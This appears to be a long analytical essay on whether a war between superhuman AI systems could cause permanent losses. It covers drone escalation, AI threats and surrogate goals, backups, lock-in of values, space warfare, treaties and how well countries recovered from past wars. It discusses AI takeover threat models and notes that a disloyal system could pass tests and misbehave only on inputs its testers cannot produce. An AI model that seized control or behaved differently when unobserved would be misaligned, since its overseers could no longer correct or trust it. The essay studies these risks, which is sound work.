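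The Existential Risk Observatory replied to Vermeer that an AI would have no need to hurry. Once people had lost control they would probably never regain it, and the AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans. On this view, the AI's lasting control makes the loss permanent, and the scale of the destruction matters much less. Survivors might recover from a war that killed nine people in ten if it left no system in charge, but they might not recover from a far less deadly war if a hostile system had entrenched itself.

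*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that complete human extermination is far less likely with several competing AI systems than with one, because the others may block any system that attempts it. This is a reasonable point about deliberate extermination, but rivalry does little to protect people from dying as a side effect of what the systems do, since two systems can block each other's weapons while both continue to pollute the atmosphere.

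### Escalation too fast for anyone to stop

Speed is dangerous because it leaves no chance to halt a war while the damage is still small. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments give AI control of fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write strict red lines into the software. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones respond too strongly and cross a further line, which sets off a larger response. Leaders who try to reverse the escalation find it technically difficult and look weak at home. The machines can keep fighting even as the people on their own side die out, and eventually almost everyone is dead.

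The scenario depends on each response being larger than the attack that provoked it. If each is one and a half times as large as the last, attacks grow to more than 3,300 times their original size after twenty responses. Diplomats would have twenty days to intervene if the systems responded once a day, but only twenty minutes if they responded once a minute. If each response is instead four fifths as large as the last, attacks shrink to about 1 per cent of their original size after twenty responses, however fast the systems act.

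Governments might give up the ability to intervene even if they understood the danger. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons if they make them more autonomous. They are certain to lose the war if the enemy does this and they do not. If granting autonomy would prevent defeat, it is the better choice unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as losing the war. The enemy can reason in the same way, and if each side runs an independent 10 per cent risk, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them loses control.

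Financial markets have already had a small accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, competing automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices known as the flash crash. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can interact in ways their owners did not expect. But it is poor evidence that the damage would last, since prices recovered most of the fall the same afternoon, and a market can recover from a bad price much more easily than a city can recover from a missile.

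AI could also make escalation less likely. Hammond and colleagues note that sufficiently robust systems might avoid some of the errors of judgement that worsen human conflicts, because they can take in more information, consider more possible outcomes and report their uncertainty more accurately. Systems that can exchange attacks within a minute might also be able to agree a ceasefire as quickly, if their owners have authorised them to.

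### Resources that could have supported future life

A war also uses up resources that could have supported people, or other beings, in the distant future. Destroying existing industry adds little to this loss. Redwood Research estimates that delaying expansion by up to about a year would lose less than a billionth of the long-run total. If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, a war that set expansion back by a century would lose less than a ten-millionth.

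The loss is large only if the fighting consumes a substantial share of the available matter and energy. Suppose two systems compete for resources worth 100, and each system's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on the contest. If each chooses the best amount to spend given what the other spends, each spends 25, and the contest uses up half of the 100. With ten equal competitors, each spends 9, and the contest uses up 90. They would all do better to divide the resources equally without fighting, if they could trust one another to disarm.

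The winner can recover some of these resources, for example by melting down weapons and reusing the metal, but not energy that has dissipated as heat. The waste would reach a cosmic scale only if the rivalry continued as the systems spread into space, which depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage there.

Resources destroyed in a war between AI systems matter to people only if somebody would otherwise have used them for something people value. This would be true if the systems were acting for two groups of people. But if both systems planned to fill space with machinery that meant nothing to anyone else, a war that destroyed half the resources would be a disaster only for the systems.

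### Threats carried out

Conflict may also lead AI systems to cause suffering on purpose. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives an example with two people. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, the resources go to something he thinks is worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. In a conflict between AI systems, the victims might be digital minds that one system created as hostages, if such minds can suffer.

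A threat causes this kind of loss only if the target refuses and the threatener then carries it out, usually with nothing left to gain. Clifton's account of incompatible commitments explains how this could happen when each system has to commit before it knows what the other has done. One may commit to never giving in while the other commits to always punishing refusal. A target may also mistake a genuine threat for a bluff. Better ways to prove that a commitment is genuine would prevent some of these mistakes but could also encourage more threats.

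Forethought argues that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value if harms weigh more heavily than goods. Suppose each unit of resources spent well produces 1 unit of good, and each unit spent on carrying out threats produces *h* units of harm. If a share *f* goes to carrying out threats, the future is worth 1 − *f* − *hf*, compared with 1 if none does.

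| Harm from each unit spent on threats (*h*) | Share of resources that halves the future's value | Share that cancels it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Nobody has measured either *h* or *f*. Forethought reached its conclusion by comparing moral theories, and concedes that it has not looked into threats in much depth. Little public research exists on threats, partly because researchers worry that discussing them could make them more likely.

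Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest making failed negotiations much less harmful by giving a system a surrogate goal, such as preventing anyone from pressing a harmless button. The system would respond to a threat to press the button exactly as it would to a threat against something it really cared about. The other side could therefore gain as much by threatening to press the button, and if neither side gave way, the only result would be somebody pressing it. The more formal version of the proposal requires each side to see how the other makes its decisions, which may not be possible between rivals.

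### Why the argument depends on what people value most

If a war caused a year of agony for a billion beings, no later recovery could undo it. Many people would weigh that year against the good lives that followed, and might judge that the future as a whole was well worth having. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. For them, a war could cause an enormous and irreversible loss without killing everyone or determining who rules afterwards, so step 1 of the argument needs much less support.

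The Center on Long-Term Risk regards catastrophic conflict as one of the most likely ways that suffering could occur on an astronomical scale. It argues that preventing conflict may also be extremely valuable to people who give suffering no special weight, because conflict could cause extinction, make other catastrophes more likely or waste a civilisation's resources. But it accepts that the case is clearer for people who prioritise reducing suffering.

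People who care mainly about human survival have reasons to be less convinced. Most of the suffering that worries the Center on Long-Term Risk could occur without changing the chance of extinction. If hostile systems have already taken control from humanity, much of what this group wants to protect may be lost before the systems go to war, so its members may prefer to focus on preventing the takeover. They may even welcome some rivalry between systems if it stops a single system from exterminating everyone. They have more reason to fear war between systems that serve different governments, because humanity would still have a future to lose.

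### Backups and rebuilding

Digital systems are much easier to restore than people. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, and a system with many copies could survive the loss of most of them. An attacker trying to eliminate a rival permanently would have to find every copy. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, it would find them all about 60 per cent of the time if there were ten copies, but only about 0.6 per cent of the time if there were a hundred.

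The copies' chances of surviving may not be independent, because a single stolen list could reveal where every copy is. The essayist A. Nobody suggests that an attacker would wait until it had access to all its rival's backups, and would use drones, hacked robots or deceived people to reach any that were offline. The essayist concedes that hidden copies might still survive. The winner would then have to watch for and suppress them while it grew stronger. The defeat would last because the winner stayed in control, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's reply about human extinction.

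Recent strikes on data centres show how redundancy can fail against deliberate attack. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones had hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged infrastructure near another in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the reporter Daryna Antoniuk wrote that the strikes hit two of the three zones in the Emirates. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once, and that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Fortune (2026) noted that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and that their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather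 than missiles.

The damage from the drone strikes in the Gulf was repairable, though Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, and the drones could not have reached a copy on another continent. The strikes and the flash crash are real events, but they don't show how much a war between superhuman systems would destroy. Every estimate of that loss rests on argument or judgement.

A surviving copy also needs hardware and electricity. Automated labour might replace these quickly if robots could mine materials and build more robots without human help, as they do in one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios. If a war destroyed 99.9 per cent of such an economy, the remainder would regain the old size in about ten years if it doubled every year, or about fifty if it doubled every five years. Either recovery would be very short compared with the future the argument concerns, so the destruction of industry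 is weak support for step 1.

Backup copies protect the AI systems fighting a war but do little to protect anyone else. A system might keep copies of itself underground or in orbit and return to full strength after a war that killed every human. Nobody can restore a dead person from a backup, and an archive of a language or a forest's DNA preserves only part of what was there. Backups also can't undo the suffering caused when a system carries out a threat.

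Backups may even widen the gap between what an AI system loses in a war and what people lose. They can make a system harder to coerce, as Baliga and Sjöström's model suggested. But if the system ignores human losses, backups also give it less reason to avoid war, while people remain as vulnerable as before. Protecting what people value would require redundancy for people too, such as shelters, food stocks and settlements that do not depend on the systems at war.

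## Could the outcome of a conflict or a settlement be locked in?

People might survive a war between AI systems with shelters and food stocks, but what they could rebuild would depend on who held power afterwards. Human conquerors grow old and die, and their successors often have different goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove this limit, letting whoever controlled the world pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

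Their argument requires only artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superhuman systems. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their definition of lock-in includes human extinction and the reign of a dictator who could step down at any time but almost certainly never will. It would also include a permanent lack of central control if groups of settlers left Earth in many directions and could never again coordinate.

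### How an institution could keep its goals

To last, an institution needs an exact record of its purpose. Writing preserves only part of what people meant, and nobody can ask those who wrote the Bible about modern technology. An AI that had studied the founders' views in detail, or a digital copy of a founder's brain, could judge cases that the founders never considered.

Digital records can also last without errors building up. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, and at each check the institution resets every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With nine, it will be wrong about once in 80 million checks. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them across the Earth and eventually across space.

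The institution then needs AI systems that pursue its goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of the problem. It could manage with human-level systems, and could spend years examining each one because no competitor would be catching up. It might also tolerate small errors, since an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop every serious violation.

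Error correction protects a stored file, but a working system has to learn about the world, and its goals may shift as it learns. To counter this, the institution could reset its systems often to a well-tested state. For important decisions, it could ask fresh copies of the original AI to judge. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

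A fresh copy would still need a briefing, which might sway it. The institution could brief several copies differently and investigate if they disagreed. It could also have systems that had learned little supervise those that had learned more. Tests would not catch every disloyal system, because one might misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would have to supervise its systems closely in such situations or inspect their internal computations. As a last resort, it could forbid its systems from considering ideas that unsettled them, or even halt philosophy and technological progress.

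Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, the institution could survive any strike or mutiny. It would mainly need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable power or escaping into space to do either. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that renting computing power probably comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. As prices fell and economies grew, even assigning one AI to watch each person would take only a small share of the institution's resources.

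Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that values could be stored and challengers suppressed. They are less sure about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out every source of change, though they know of no credible objection to complete stability. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

All of this is about what is feasible. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want such an institution, and acknowledge it is possible that almost nobody would choose to build one they could not later change. They also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which a decisive victory in a war between superhuman systems could provide.

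Victory could also make new methods of control practical. The winner can halt technological progress to protect its goals, which it could not do while it had a rival because the rival would have overtaken it.

The same methods could also preserve democratic voting or basic human rights, so step 1 of the argument for accommodation requires the victor's rule to be bad as well as lasting.

### From ten years in power to permanent rule

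A victor would not need all these safeguards immediately. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold power for ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their remaining lives faster than they aged.

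Whether the method works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81 per cent. If each of these periods instead carries a 10 per cent risk, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, but it still has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A war that gave one side control for a decade might therefore decide the outcome permanently.

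MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country, company or alliance will come to dominate the world in the decades after AGI. If AI speeds up its own development, progress may become so fast that a small lead soon turns into an unbeatable one. A power that dominated the world would lack the foreign competitors that have often forced governments to change.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either very good or worthless, with equal probability. An event that moved the chance of the good future to either 79 or 21 per cent would remove about a third of the variance. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, and others could reasonably give very different ones.

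He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or the loss of human control to AI. If he is right, many of this century's permanent outcomes could result from elections, coups, treaties or the division of property, without any war between AI systems. People who care about the long-run future would then have to examine the terms of a peace as closely as the danger of a war.

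### Would rivals keep the future open?

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove most of what stopped past rulers from keeping things as they were, including ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring a whole society. But he sees little reason to expect technology to end competition between societies, so a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

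Karnofsky suggests that competition might end in three ways. The first society to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress within months and take over. The great powers could divide up the galaxy and promise to stay within their borders. Or settlements in space could be easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident in this reasoning, and thinks most of his wider case would hold without it.

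Lock-in has one advantage over openness because a society that stays open can choose lock-in later and may then never get the chance to reverse it. Even a small annual chance of choosing lock-in becomes a large one over a long enough period.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality does not guarantee stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software decays even though it does not age. Hanson also doubts that a single AI could improve suddenly enough to take over the world. He expects any power that did dominate Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

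The comparison with cities leaves out part of the case for lock-in. An AI institution could come close to bringing back its founders to train and supervise each new generation, which no city can do.

The objection that software decays is harder to answer. Old programs often fail because the systems around them have changed, and an AI restored from a very old copy might understand its original goals perfectly but be unable to run a modern economy. It would need updates, and each update could make its goals drift. A dominant institution could reduce the problem by slowing change everywhere, but a system with rivals could not. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger during a rivalry than after one side has won.

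If he is right about aliens, there is a limit to how long a victory could last, but a billion years of bad rule would still be an enormous loss. *AGI and Lock-in* counts value lock-in as important if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

### War between settled star systems

If neither side wins outright, the future may depend on whether a system can take territory that a rival has already settled. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that defenders would have the advantage in a war between two civilisations that each controlled a galaxy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours discusses this scenario using the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart.

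A laser would arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker in Andromeda would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would need another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could predict the positions of stars and planets well enough to hit them after that delay, but not the positions of billions of small habitats that changed course at random.

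Missiles travelling close to the speed of light could correct their aim on the way, but they would give the defender time to react. A missile at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. A small push from the defender would be enough to send it into empty space. An invasion fleet would do even worse, because it would have to slow down to arrive, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years while it did.

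An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections. The most important is that a laser beam spreads as it travels. By the critique's formula, an infrared beam from a transmitter 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a circle with a radius of almost 30 million kilometres after crossing between the galaxies. Keeping the radius to 300 kilometres would require a transmitter almost 100 million kilometres wide, about two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique says the transmitter would have to be at least 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance, but that does not follow from its formula for infrared light.

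If this objection is right, small targets would be safer, but a planet would still be destroyed. In Wiblin's account, the attacker fires with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. Even spread across the wider circle, enough of that power would reach the Earth to break it apart within a day.

The critique also objects that pushing a missile aside is harder than it sounds. To make a million-tonne missile miss a target 100 kilometres across from one light-hour away, the defender would need about 10²⁰ joules, roughly as much as all the electricity people now use in a year. But accelerating the missile to 90 per cent of the speed of light would take at least 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, so the defender still has an enormous energy advantage. The critique accepts that defence probably still wins, because light spreads out as it travels, which makes it harder for attackers to see their targets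 and to aim at them.

Its objection about symmetry is more damaging. Millidge assumed two equally advanced civilisations, and equals are the least likely to overrun each other. If Karnofsky is right that a lead of a few months could be worth centuries of progress, a settlement that could easily be defended against an equal might be impossible to defend against whoever developed advanced AI first.

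Shorter distances help the attacker. Between stars four light years apart, a laser's aim would be only eight years out of date, and the defender would get about five months' warning of a missile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light. MacAskill still thinks it more likely than not that the defender of a star system has the advantage, though he is not confident. He adds that a defender could surround its system with dust, which would be devastating to anything hitting it at such speeds, or threaten to destroy its own resources so that an attacker would gain nothing.

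None of these protections would help two AI systems whose data centres were on the same planet. Even if defence has the advantage in space, rivals on Earth could still fight over who gets there first.

### What each answer would mean

If defence has the advantage over attack, early shares of space could last almost indefinitely. Wiblin describes a relatively brief settlement phase, perhaps a few million years, after which whoever holds a galaxy probably keeps it. Wars would be rare because attackers would lose more than they gained. But bargaining beforehand would matter a great deal, and a system that let its rival expand first might never recover the share it gave up.

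The decisive period could also come early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups that were most powerful at the time could hold most resources from then on. Auctioning the star systems instead would favour whoever was richest at the time.

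If attack has the advantage over defense, a system could later retake what it had conceded, but its rival could also take more. Conflict could recur until one side defeated the others or all of them accepted a common authority. Even if conflict never ended, the range of long-run outcomes might be narrow. Karnofsky suggests that endless military competition could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources, because those that cared about anything else would fall behind.

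Defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, would not make everyone safe, because a weapon that is useless for conquest may still be able to destroy everything. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything it reached. He argues that with enough independent civilisations, the chance that one eventually causes such a disaster becomes very high unless some authority can restrain them all. Secure borders could make that authority harder to establish.

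MacAskill points out that even if borders were fixed, ideas could still spread between societies that never conquered one another, and owners could trade or give away their territory. Peaceful change would remain possible if the owners were willing to consider it.

### Treaties that never expire

Rival systems may fail to make peace because neither trusts the other to keep its promises. AI could help with this. MacAskill describes a treaty that two countries enforce by training an AI to understand and uphold its terms. Both would then build all their police and military systems to obey the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to check that they comply. Neither could break the agreement later, because its own forces would refuse to help.

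Each side would need to understand the other's AI systems well enough to find a hidden loyalty, which nobody can reliably do today. If that became possible, the treaty could spare both sides war and endless preparation for it. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that groups with very different values could jointly design an AI that represented a compromise between them and give it the power to enforce that compromise.

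An unbreakable treaty may also be impossible to correct. Every later division of resources could then depend on one side's fear of war when the treaty was signed. The treaty could also make an honest mistake permanent. MacAskill argued in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses about a good future risks permanent errors that nobody can yet see.

Suppose two systems each expect to receive 50 units of resources a year for 1,000 years, and one of them accepts 30 a year to avoid a war. If the parties return to equal shares after 20 years, it loses 400 units, less than 1 per cent of what it expected. If the terms are permanent, it loses 20,000 units, or 40 per cent. A war in which it lost everything would be 125 times as bad as the temporary concession but only 2.5 times as bad as the permanent one. In the first case of the earlier decision model, accommodation was worthwhile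 only if war was more than about 8.6 times as bad as exploitation.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. For an agreement between AI systems, the limit could instead be a set amount of computation, since the systems might do centuries' worth of thinking in a year. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

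Governments used a similar method when they founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Cautious AI systems might likewise accept terms for 20 years that they would fight rather than accept permanently.

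An expiry date brings back some of the danger the treaty removed. As the date approaches, each side has a reason to prepare in case talks fail, and the side that has grown faster can demand more. The parties could extend the old terms automatically while they negotiate, but whoever benefits from those terms could then delay indefinitely.

They could also create a central authority to manage each renewal. Hanson warns that any body strong enough to limit competition could itself impose lasting values on everyone. MacAskill's book acknowledges this difficulty as a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

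A treaty's expiry also does not return what a party took while the treaty was in force. If defenders have the advantage in space, a system that let its rival settle a thousand stars under a 20-year agreement could not expect to get them back in year 21. MacAskill therefore suggests delaying the large-scale use of space resources, for example with a clause making any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Rival AI systems could do the same by conceding things they can later redistribute, such as income or access to computing power, and postponing the division of territory that neither could retake.

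## How lasting were the effects of past great-power wars?

The countries that lost the two world wars had mostly regained their prosperity within a generation, although bombing and invasion had ruined many of their cities. If recovery from a war between superhuman AI systems would be similar, step 1 of the argument for accommodation is much weaker. But economies recovered far better than anything else did, and under conditions that a war between AI systems might remove.

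### Economies and cities

Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, tracked the power of winners, losers and neutral countries before and after major wars, using 32 cases. War made little lasting difference to winners and neutrals. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat faded over 15 to 20 years, a pattern Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor.

A country that catches up after a war still doesn't recover the output it lost in the meantime. If defeat halves its output and the gap then closes steadily over 18 years, it loses the equivalent of four and a half years of normal output. The method also works only for countries that still exist, which excludes Austria-Hungary because it lost the First World War and broke up.

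Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) follows 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Allied bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings and two thirds of the productive capacity in 66 of these cities. Since cities also grow and shrink for other reasons, Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 came from the bombing. They then checked whether later growth made up for that loss.

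Japanese cities largely recovered from the bombing of the Second World War. For every 10 percentage points of growth a city lost to bombing, it grew about 10.5 points more between 1947 and 1960 than it otherwise would have. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the rebound was 7.6 points by 1960 and 10.3 points by 1965. The atomic bombs immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, yet both cities returned to their earlier growth trends. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, even Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years, although the bomb had destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that bombed cities typically regained the industries they had before the war.

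These studies compare Japanese cities with one another, so they could not detect a loss that every city shared. Most of the people missing from the bombed cities were still alive. In cities with casualties, deaths averaged 1 per cent of the population, and far more people had left because they had nowhere to live.

Vietnam was much poorer than Japan, and American aircraft dropped at least three times as many bombs by weight on Indochina as they had in the Second World War. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts to test whether the damage had left some in a poverty trap, too poor to save and invest enough to recover. American forces might have bombed districts that would have been poor anyway, so the study predicted each district's bombing from its distance to the 17th parallel. Cold War negotiators had made that line the border between North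 and South in 1954, for reasons that had little to do with local economies.

By this method, an average level of bombing raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, which is small compared with the average rate of 41 per cent. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 3.5, so the bombing may have had no lasting effect on poverty. Heavily bombed provinces were somewhat poorer in the early 1990s but then grew faster. In a 2023 corrigendum, Miguel and Roland corrected an error that had placed districts about 2 degrees too far north and reported that their findings were largely unchanged.

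Miguel and Roland could not estimate how rich Vietnam as a whole would have become without the war. In 2005 its income per person was $3,256, compared with $8,666 in Thailand, though the two countries differed in many other ways. They also warn of a bias across the field. Countries that recover well are more likely to collect the statistics such studies need, while a country whose government has collapsed may leave no usable data.

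Laos recovered less evenly. In *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, Yamada and Yamada (2021) used satellite measurements of villages' night-time light to estimate economic activity. They found no robust lasting effect in the south, but in the north the bombing still reduced development 40 years later. Heavier bombing does not explain the difference, because southern villages received on average more than three times as many bombs per square kilometre. An estimated 30 per cent of the bombs dropped on Laos failed to explode, and Yamada and Yamada think the contaminated land probably still slows the country's development.

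### Lives, states and institutions

A city's population can recover after a war even if its former residents and their descendants never return. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union annexed the German city of Königsberg, expelled the remaining Germans and renamed it Kaliningrad. The city now has more residents than it did in 1939, but very few of them descend from the people who lived there before the war.

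Some peoples and cultures never recovered. Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, including around nine in ten of Poland's Jews, and within a few years ended a Yiddish-speaking society that had existed in eastern Europe for centuries. In the 1750s the Qing empire destroyed the Dzungar khanate, its main rival in Inner Asia. Most of the Dzungar people were massacred, died of smallpox or fled, and the Qing settled other peoples in their homeland.

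States have disappeared too. *State Death* (Fazal, 2007) notes that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. The count also includes many small German and Italian states that joined larger nations, a change many of their citizens welcomed. A few states have come back. Russia, Prussia and Austria abolished Poland in 1795, and Poles regained a state 123 years later, in 1918, when all three empires were collapsing.

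Violent state death has been rare since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has backed, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences change. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Fazal wrote that no country had tried to conquer another internationally recognised country outright since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Lemke's *How States Die* defines states more broadly to include groups that control territory without foreign recognition. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he finds that conflict often strengthens states, but defeat makes their death more likely.

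Defeated countries that survived often had to live under institutions chosen by the victor. The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea in 1945, and after a war that killed millions, the border settled close to the original line, where it remains. Germany stayed divided until 1990, and the political settlement could affect how its cities recovered. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that bombed cities in West Germany regained their populations much as Japanese cities had, while cities in East Germany followed a different pattern.

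War can also damage institutions in places where output recovers. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, studied an algorithm that the United States used to help choose bombing targets in Vietnam, which rounded the scores it gave to each place. Places just above and just below a rounding threshold were nearly identical but received different amounts of bombing. The bombing weakened local government, reduced non-communist civic activity and strengthened the insurgency it was meant to defeat. Miguel and Roland's figures on poverty and electricity could not have revealed this damage. However, these effects occurred during the war, so they do not show how long the damage lasted.

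Lasting political change was sometimes an improvement. In 1946, American occupation officials drafted a constitution for Japan that went unamended for more than 75 years. West Germany became a stable democracy, and most Germans came to reject the values for which their government had fought. In both countries, the war's political results lasted much longer than its physical damage. Under a theory of lock-in, we would expect the same of a war between AI systems, although nobody can assume that the winner's institutions would be good.

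### How large could a war become?

Every recovery described so far followed a war of a size that people have already experienced. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Aaron Clauset, 2018) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the sizes of those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths roughly follow a power law. On its central estimate, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people in battle is proportional to *x*^(−0.53). This means that, of the wars above any given size in that range, about 30 per cent are at least ten times that size and 2.6 per cent are at least 1,000 times that size.

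Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme cases are much more common than they are for something like height. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, so measuring a few hundred people gives a good idea of how tall the next one could be, but measuring a few hundred wars doesn't give a good idea of how large the next war could be.

A war ten times as deadly is about 0.3 times as likely, so each tenfold increase in deaths adds about three times as much to the average death toll as the previous one did. Most of the average comes from the few largest wars, and it would be infinite if there were no limit on how large a war could be.

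The number of deaths in a war must have a limit, since a war cannot kill more people than exist, but the average per war depends heavily on what that limit is. With a limit of 17 million battle deaths, roughly the number in the Second World War, Clauset's estimate implies an average of about 300,000 for wars above his threshold. With a limit of 8 billion, the average is about 5.6 million, or 18 times as high. We cannot tell from the historical record which limit is right, because the difference between the averages comes entirely from wars larger than any that have happened.

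The absence of a total catastrophe in past wars is weak evidence of safety, just as years of peace are. If each of Clauset's 95 wars had the same chance of destroying civilisation, the fact that none did would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance was below about 3 per cent per war. Even that overstates the evidence, because nobody could have compiled the record if one of the wars had ended civilisation.

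Researchers disagree about whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset simulated a world in which the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes never changed. The simulations often produced both periods as violent as the one that included the world wars and periods as quiet as the one that followed. He concluded that the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

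In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often states use force relative to their opportunities to do so. He found that this rate fell after the Cold War, but found no long-run decline across two centuries and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) reanalysed the same 95 wars to estimate when the distribution of battle deaths most likely changed. They reached a more hopeful conclusion, finding evidence of a change for the better, most likely around 1950. Their method used wars of all sizes, while Clauset's power law described only the larger ones. Both analyses could be partly right if ordinary wars have become less deadly while the danger of an enormous one remains. Too few enormous wars have occurred to settle whether that is the case. Some scholars attribute the long absence of war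 between great powers to nuclear weapons, which may have made such a war less likely but much worse if it came.

This dispute is about wars between states. AI could change how often wars start, how fast they escalate and how much they destroy, so a war between superhuman systems might not come from the same distribution. For step 1, the statistics mainly undermine the reassuring inference that the next great war should be about as bad as the previous ones.

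### Why past losers could recover

Enough people survived past great-power wars to rebuild. Even in Hiroshima, most residents survived the bomb, and Japan's economy needed the workers who remained. After a war between AI systems, the economy might not need human survivors in the same way. If robots did the rebuilding, output could recover while people had no share in it. The economic measures that make past recoveries look impressive would then be poor measures of human welfare.

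The land also remained usable. Davis and Weinstein think Japanese cities recovered largely because their harbours, rivers and plains were as valuable after the war as before it. The unexploded bombs in Laos are a small example of a war damaging the land itself. If rival AI systems poisoned the air or overheated the planet in a race to expand their industry, human survivors would lose natural advantages that Hiroshima kept even after the atomic bomb.

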